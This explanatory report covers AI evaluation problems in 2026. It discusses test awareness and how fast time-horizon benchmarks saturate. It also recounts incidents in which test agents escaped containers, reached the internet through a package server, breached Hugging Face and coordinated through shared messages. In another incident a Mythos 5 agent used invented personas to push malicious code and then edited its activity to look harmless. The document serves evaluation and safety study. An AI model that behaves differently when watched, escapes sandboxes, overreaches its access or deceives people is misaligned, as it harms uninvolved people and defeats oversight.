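A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, though its reasoning sometimes shows that it has. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming, and Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 significantly more often stated its awareness of being tested than earlier models did. These rates depend heavily on the kind of test, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found almost no such remarks in its tasks.

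A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They used a probe, a simple calculation on that activity, to separate test questions from ordinary conversation. The probe scored above 0.7 for every model, though it may have picked up some of the differences in subject and style between the two sets of prompts. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading barely predicted which answers would. When the team strengthened the internal signal in four of the models, those models mentioned being tested more often.

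Anthropic's researchers found a similar gap in Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary of their analysis in *Evaluation Awareness*, about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests showed signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed signs only internally, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Someone who read only the text would have found about one in seven of the turns with clear signs.

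### How recognition affects behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got better safety scores. This correlation could have another cause, since an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and deserve a refusal. Experiments that change a model's internal activity are more informative. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering the signal for test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

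Anthropic tried the same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic acknowledged that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it was in tests. It also offered another explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model spots a suspicious request, and that it would do the same with a real user.

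Other results point to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score therefore doesn't prove that a model is faking its good behaviour. But evaluators can't assume that test awareness is harmless in the particular model they are testing. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model had mentioned being tested so often.

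Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the runs it takes for real. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in 1% of test runs, while customers could see it in up to 5% of theirs. Tests can instead overstate misbehaviour if a model recognises a simulation and does something it would not do where people could be hurt, as AISI considered possible for GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks.

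A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some conclusions more than others. An agent that breaks into a well-isolated cyber range without cheating has the skill to do so, even if it knew the range was a test. An agent that fails may lack the skill or may have held back on purpose. Even a long series of clean runs is weak evidence that a model will not choose to misbehave, because a model trying to pass the test would also behave well. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card, stating that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

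### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to deal with cheating is to read the transcripts. UK AISI does this by hand for all the capability tests it publishes, and believes that no cheating has inflated those results. But its cheating study alone produced more than 2,000 runs, so it has released software to help, including Transect, which lets evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the record.

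Automated readers make mistakes too. When Anthropic improved the one it had used on BrowseComp, it found three unintended solutions that the first version had missed in the best single-agent run. Reviewers may also lack access to a model's full reasoning, which is why AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. AISI also worries that evaluators will have less time for careful reading if developers release models faster.

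Evaluators can also check beforehand that each task is solvable. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error, and the agent tried so persistently to work around it that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. The usual check is to run a known solution in the finished environment, ideally again just before the test, since a later change can break a working task. This shows that the task can be solved as intended but doesn't rule out cheating, so evaluators need to look for shortcuts separately.

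Better statistics help evaluators account for chance. In the invented test with 40 honest solves in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 30% to 50% if the runs are independent, but they often aren't. Evaluators learn less about tasks in general from five attempts at each of 20 tasks than from one attempt at each of 100, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. AISI's software HiBayES accounts for this grouping. Another of its tools, optstop, continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which frees money for the tasks that need more runs.

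A larger sample would not settle how to score runs that cheated, however. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the confidence interval would shrink to about two points, but the success rate would still be 40%, 57% or 70% depending on the scoring rule. The best practice is to publish all three rates, along with the token budget and whether the curve was still rising when the runs stopped.

Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to correct. Li and colleagues recommend measuring it alongside every safety test, which can alert readers to an unreliable result but doesn't correct it. More realistic tests should help, but their experiments show that realism is difficult to achieve. When they had the model under test rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, traces of the original model still affected the ratings. Changing a model's internal activity can show whether awareness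 affects its behaviour, but outsiders can rarely do this with a closed model, and the change may have other effects.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed this and other misbehaviour and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish a model that has learned to avoid detection from an honest one, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to try.

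## Measurements of how fast models outgrow their tests

Evaluators learn little from a test whose tasks are too easy, even if the model has a generous budget, doesn't cheat and behaves naturally. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, a better one can hardly score higher, and evaluators call the test saturated. They can measure how quickly models approach saturation by giving successive models the same tasks. METR has done this with software tasks and AISI with hacking tasks, and the best models reached the limits of both sets in the spring of 2026.

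### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For example, two attempts of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours instead of 5. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

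The agent then attempts each task six times, or about eight in earlier rounds, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, T. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, p is one half. With h at 16 hours and b at 1, for instance, a model has an 80% chance on a 4-hour task, 50% on a 16-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task.

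The horizon describes how hard the work is for people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The horizon also averages over uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

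### The series and its ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the horizons of models since 2023. The horizon for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 3.5 minutes. The table continues the series. Its figure for o3 comes from the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

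| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | Suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1.8 hours | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 1.1 |

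The values are approximate and depend on METR's methods. The new suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 2.3 hours to 3.6. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve fitting that pulls estimates away from extreme values. This lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model solves almost all of the tasks, METR has to guess that length.

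The measurements had become imprecise well before the notice. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on the original suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the model could be as good as the upper end of that range, but it had too few long tasks to rule that out.

### How long a suite stays informative

If the best model's horizon is h today and doubles every D months, it will be h × 2^(t/D) after t months. The suite reaches its limit when this equals C, the longest horizon it can measure. Solving for t gives

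t = D × log2(C/h)

For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 5.3 hours and C is 16 hours, so the horizon has to triple to reach C, or about 1.6 doublings. The number of months this takes depends on the assumed doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 5.3 to 16 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for models since 2019 | 11 months |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 6.8 months |
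| 4 months | A round figure close to several 2026 estimates | 6.3 months |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 4.6 months |

METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025 and posted the 16-hour notice 140 days (4.6 months) later, almost exactly when the shortest doubling time predicted. The match is partly luck, because both dates depend on when METR finished its work, and Mythos Preview may have been well past 16 hours. But METR had calculated the 89-day doubling time in January, before it posted the notice, and the seven-month figure would have predicted that models would reach the ceiling in November.

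The formula also implies that doubling the length of METR's longest tasks would extend the suite's useful life by only one doubling time, which may be three or four months. METR added longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and posted the notice 99 days after releasing the suite.

An error in h has a fairly small effect on the estimate of how long the suite will last. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the horizon had to grow by another third of a doubling to outgrow the suite. The suite would then last about a month longer at the fastest doubling time and a little over two months longer at the slowest.

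In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, C and h change together, so the errors cancel out and the formula gives the same lifetime. The lifetime is wrong if METR's fastest workers happened to get the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

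The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for AI. Beyond that, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The increase from 5.3 to 16 hours falls within the range where difficulty rises regularly. But the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 include models whose horizons were still in the easier range, so they may exaggerate how fast horizons grow on long tasks.

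Finally, the formula treats progress as smooth, though models arrive one at a time. A single release can outgrow a suite that seemed to have months left. Evaluators also have to measure h under the same conditions throughout, because a larger token budget or a more lenient rule for scoring cheating raises it immediately.

### The competing doubling times

Estimates of the doubling time D differ mostly because they start from different dates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The intervals do not quite overlap, which is fairly good evidence that growth sped up. METR rounds the 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

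For someone planning a test for next year, recent growth matters more than the average since GPT-2. But a short period contains few models, and a burst of progress may end. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January release, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly.

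That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 5.3 to 16 hours would take 5.7 months. These figures are second-hand, but they lie between METR's January estimates.

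*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software economics, fits its own trend to METR's data and follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above the 16-hour ceiling. The rule is sensible because those values are unreliable, but it also removes the strongest models. Between May and November, a trend fitted this way therefore could not show whether progress at the frontier was speeding up or slowing down.

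### AISI's hacking tests

AISI keeps a similar series for hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a suite of short, self-contained tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It measures the horizon at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens.

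In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single outlier explained the result. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI did not know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

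These tests also had a ceiling, since the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable across models, but it also artificially extends the time the suite remains useful.

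AISI's estimates show that predictions from a trend can be far off about when models will outgrow a test suite. AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about 5.5 doublings, which would take 26 months at AISI's faster rate and 44 at its slower one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached 12 hours in less than eight months. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, so this comparison could exaggerate the error. But even a model with twice its horizon would have needed 21 months to reach 12 hours at the faster rate.

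Progress on AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", was just as abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to do so. A newer checkpoint of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

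With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, so they overlap widely. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This is better evidence that it was stronger. AISI concluded that a later version of a model can change the institute's view of the frontier without any new release. An institute that tests an early checkpoint may therefore overestimate how long the test will remain useful.

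### The time needed to build new tests

Release dates give a rough idea of how often evaluators manage to replace a test. METR published its original suite in March 2025, Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 and the longer tasks in November, with about ten months between releases. AISI had two ranges in May 2026 and was developing harder ones, some with active defenders. It reported results from a new range, Zero Energy, in December.

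These intervals show how long the outside world had to wait, not how long METR took to build the new tasks. METR's staff did other work in between and may have begun the new tasks long before the old ones ran out. The update of 20 November came 196 days after the notice of 8 May. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best model's horizon grows to about three and a half times its length in that period. By the time of the update, OpenAI had been offering GPT-6 Astra for 11 weeks.

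A ten-month cycle would have been just about adequate if horizons doubled every seven months. At 2026 rates, it leaves METR without a reliable measurement of the best models for much of the year, unless METR sets each new ceiling much higher than it needs at the time.

Suites with very long tasks are expensive to build because someone has to establish how long the tasks take people. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a suite needs tasks of about 400 hours to last a year. A single timed attempt at one such task would take a skilled worker ten weeks. METR would want several attempts, and some would fail. The times can instead be estimated, as AISI did for most of its hacking tasks, which is quicker but leaves more doubt about what the horizon means.

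METR's November update gives little evidence that AI models can shorten the work by building tests themselves. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on MIT Technology Review. For now, the supply of new tests depends on people, including the range builders Ghanem described as scarce.

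The evaluation itself is much shorter. METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete roughly 1,000 runs, fix broken tasks or equipment, and check for cheating. Even at the fastest doubling time, the frontier horizon grows by only about 11% in two weeks. Deeper studies take longer. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The horizon could grow by about 80% in that time.

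A test is more likely to be too easy when the model arrives than to go out of date while evaluators are running it. Nobody can build a replacement in two weeks, or in the 30 days a government institute might have, so evaluators have to design tests for models they have not seen. AISI tried to do this with Zero Energy, but the Astra models got through it the first time AISI tested them.

### Evidence that tests last longer

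METR's and AISI's horizons both come from tasks that a computer can score, in fields where developers have trained their models intensively. Other measurements suggest steadier progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index, and the best model's score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If models were outgrowing their tests at an increasing rate, one might expect the index to accelerate too.

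The steady rise in Epoch's index is weaker evidence against short test lifetimes than it seems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay by Naam from November 2026, uses the rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A rise of fourteen points a year then means that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. A straight line on Epoch's index therefore corresponds to a constant, short doubling time on METR's measure. The straight line is evidence against a further acceleration since 2024, but an evaluator can still expect to replace a test suite every year or sooner.

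Some evidence also suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR found that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the whole frontier sped up that much, the lifetimes calculated above would roughly halve. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam added that Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals.

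Naam's main objection is that benchmark horizons have little to do with real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents to calculate the length of tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time. The result was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its task times are closer to what a newcomer would need than to what someone who knows the project would need.

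A test built from such work would last much longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. On the shorter tasks, the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that pace, agents would reach 90% in about another 16 months. This projection uses only two points from the company's own data, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. That would help a test drawn from live work, because harder tasks would keep replacing those that had become easy.

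Outsiders cannot run such a test because they do not have the company's tasks and a person often has to judge the results. METR's November update partly follows this approach by including open-ended tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models should take longer to saturate tasks like these, but grading also takes longer, which is a problem when testers have only brief access to a model.

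Hacking is a narrow field, and how long a test suite lasts varies between fields and set-ups. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning. In that set-up, their time horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, so a suite with the same headroom as METR's would last 13 to 20 months.

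For most tests, nobody can do this calculation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for agents and found only one, GAIA, that clearly reports how long its tasks take people at each level of difficulty. Models' results on written questions can instead be compared with experts' scores, which are 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry on AISI's questions. Models have far surpassed the experts in biology, so those questions no longer show whether a model knows as much as a specialist, though they can still rank models until scores approach 100%.

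Evaluators can also use an old test suite for longer by requiring a higher success rate. Naam's version of METR's chart shows Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours, two doublings below the 16-hour limit. At four months per doubling, METR could track progress at 80% for about eight months after it can no longer do so at 50%. The estimate would be rough because both horizons come from the same curve, but AISI's series already uses the 80% standard.

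The results of a saturated test also remain valid. When Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", AISI learned that a model could take over a small, undefended company network without help. If a safety rule depends only on whether a model can do this, the range is sufficient. AISI needs a harder one to find out how far a model exceeds that threshold, or whether its successor is more dangerous.

Old tests remain useful for weaker models. In a later comparison, AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short hacking tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 on the ranges. That put it 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI can therefore still use a range that no longer separates the leading models, for a few months, as a warning that models anyone can download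 will soon have the same skill.

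## Incidents in test environments in 2026 and the repairs

By the summer of 2026, models had become too capable for some of the sandboxes as well as the tasks inside them. Agents under test reached the live internet in three ways and attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

| Tests | Internet access the testers intended | How the agents got online | Most serious known act |
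| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's cyber tests, July | Software downloads through an internal server | They exploited flaws in that server | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Developers' tests with Irregular, from April | None | A misconfiguration left the network open | Anthropic's models breached real organisations |
| AISI's cyber test, July | Open internet | AISI allowed it | Attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project |

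### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve a flag. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release, both without the filters that customers' versions have. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each agent worked in its own container with no direct route to the internet. To install software, the agents could contact a shared package server inside OpenAI's network, and that server had an internet connection.

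On 8 July, agents found a way to make the server fetch things from the internet for them. They looked for solutions to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. They used flaws in the company's systems and login details that some of its users had accidentally exposed online, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

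Agents in separate runs also left messages for one another on the package server, so what one agent discovered was available to all. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Most already had the right flag, because the published code for ExploitGym makes it easy to work out. But some had read that the public version also checks whether the agent found the flag by the intended route, so they kept looking for a proper solution. OpenAI's own scorer did not check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that days of intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

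On 9 July, two agents had also separately escaped their containers and taken full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that AISI published in March, tests for this kind of container escape. One of the agents then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent got around them through a shared package server.

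### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. It tried to reach them through the package server and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the people on call said the run did not need to be stopped.

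Then, on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it crashed. The responders found that an agent had gained administrator rights, took the server offline and repaired the flaw they knew about. They didn't know how much the internal team had seen in May. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back online the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. The record supports that reading, since OpenAI's tools raised alarms and people responded, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests knew all the facts.

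Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not investigate its agents until 19 July, when another alert, this one about unusual use of credentials in its research systems, prompted it to do so. It linked the agents to the attack the following day, when credentials it had recovered from them matched those that Hugging Face had already replaced. By then, agents had had internet access for 12 days.

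OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If the allegation is even partly right, the published accounts describe only a small share of the incidents.

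### One supplier, four developers

OpenAI also had an incident in tests run with the security company Irregular, in which a misconfiguration gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google access to the internet. The agents did not have to bypass any barrier to get online.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Kumari lists the package case among the year's incidents in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic published an analysis of the case on 9 September. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, which the company's first search had missed.

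That omission affects everyone's figures. A company reviewing old test runs will find the kinds of behaviour it knows to look for, and an agent attacking a stranger's server leaves much the same record as one attacking a machine in the range. One search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations.

OpenAI said that the Irregular incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and did not involve Astra, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Meta's incident involved Muse Spark, and Kumari writes that it exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* names Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that disclosed undesired behaviour by agents.

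Because the four developers shared a supplier, one configuration error explains all four cases, and we cannot count them as four independent failures of care. Sharing a supplier also makes it more likely that all four developers are exposed at once. Suppose that any supplier has a 5% chance of making such an error. The chance that all four are exposed is 1 in 160,000 if they use unconnected suppliers, but 1 in 20 if they share one. The average number of developers affected is the same, but those who share a supplier are affected together, so they cannot look to one another's tests for reassurance.

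Sharing a supplier also has advantages, since one fix protects every customer and one developer's discovery can warn the rest. Few firms can build good cyber ranges, so developers can't easily spread their tests across many suppliers. But they can check a supplier's network themselves before the first run, which takes much less skill than building it. Trying to load an outside web page from the agent's machine would detect a plainly open connection, though not a hidden route like the one through OpenAI's package server.

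### AISI's open internet connection

UK AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI found no attempt to break out of these machines, so there was no sandbox escape by the usual definition.

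In 10 of the 122 runs, agents used the connection AISI had left open to commit 19 unsanctioned acts against real people and organisations. Most were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also offered to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

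A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agents' acts began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. The team saw this through general monitoring of the institute's systems, as AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents had been active for up to three days by then.

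AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't think this error fully explains the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

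The report gives the number of acts by each model, which is enough to infer the number of runs. Both acts by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been by Mythos 5. The intervals below treat the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Share | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
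| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such acts, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But that figure overstates the evidence for a difference, because the runs weren't independent. A Mythos 5 agent that found the accounts and instructions of an earlier one could misbehave more easily, so the nine runs may stem from far fewer separate decisions. The faulty prompts may also have been more common among one model's runs. The counts justify a suspicion about Mythos 5 and a proper experiment to test it, but they are almost no help in estimating how often customers would see such behaviour.

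AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, though the two were still working out the scope.

### Why Mythos 5 carried on

AISI and Anthropic each published experiments of this kind on 23 October. AISI (2026) wanted to know how alignment failures, as distinct from security failures, had contributed to the incident.

Its researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had supposedly done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked about as often. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly,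 it said that this would harm real people.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. According to The Indian Express, it never wrongly argued that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, in which a model favors the conclusion that lets it finish its task.

One difficulty with the experiment is that the people in the rebuilt version were simulated, so the model may have picked up on something artificial and reached a true conclusion that it justified badly. But it reasoned the same way in July, when the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model believed that nobody could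 be hurt. This advice bears on the simulated supply-chain attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out in AISI's testing, where such beliefs had made the result hard to interpret.

Anthropic restarted the July transcript many times from one point. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Every replay began with a history that Mythos 5 had written and that already led towards the attack, so the 83% is not a general rate of misconduct. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same point.

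*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged the behaviour severe. Newer models did better in the analyses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the newer models may be no safer with real targets, and repeating the same experiment can't show which explanation is right.

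### Faults of set-up or of the models

One view is that these incidents were accidents of testing. Evaluators had switched off safeguards and given some agents tasks they could not solve honestly. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been answered correctly by any model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

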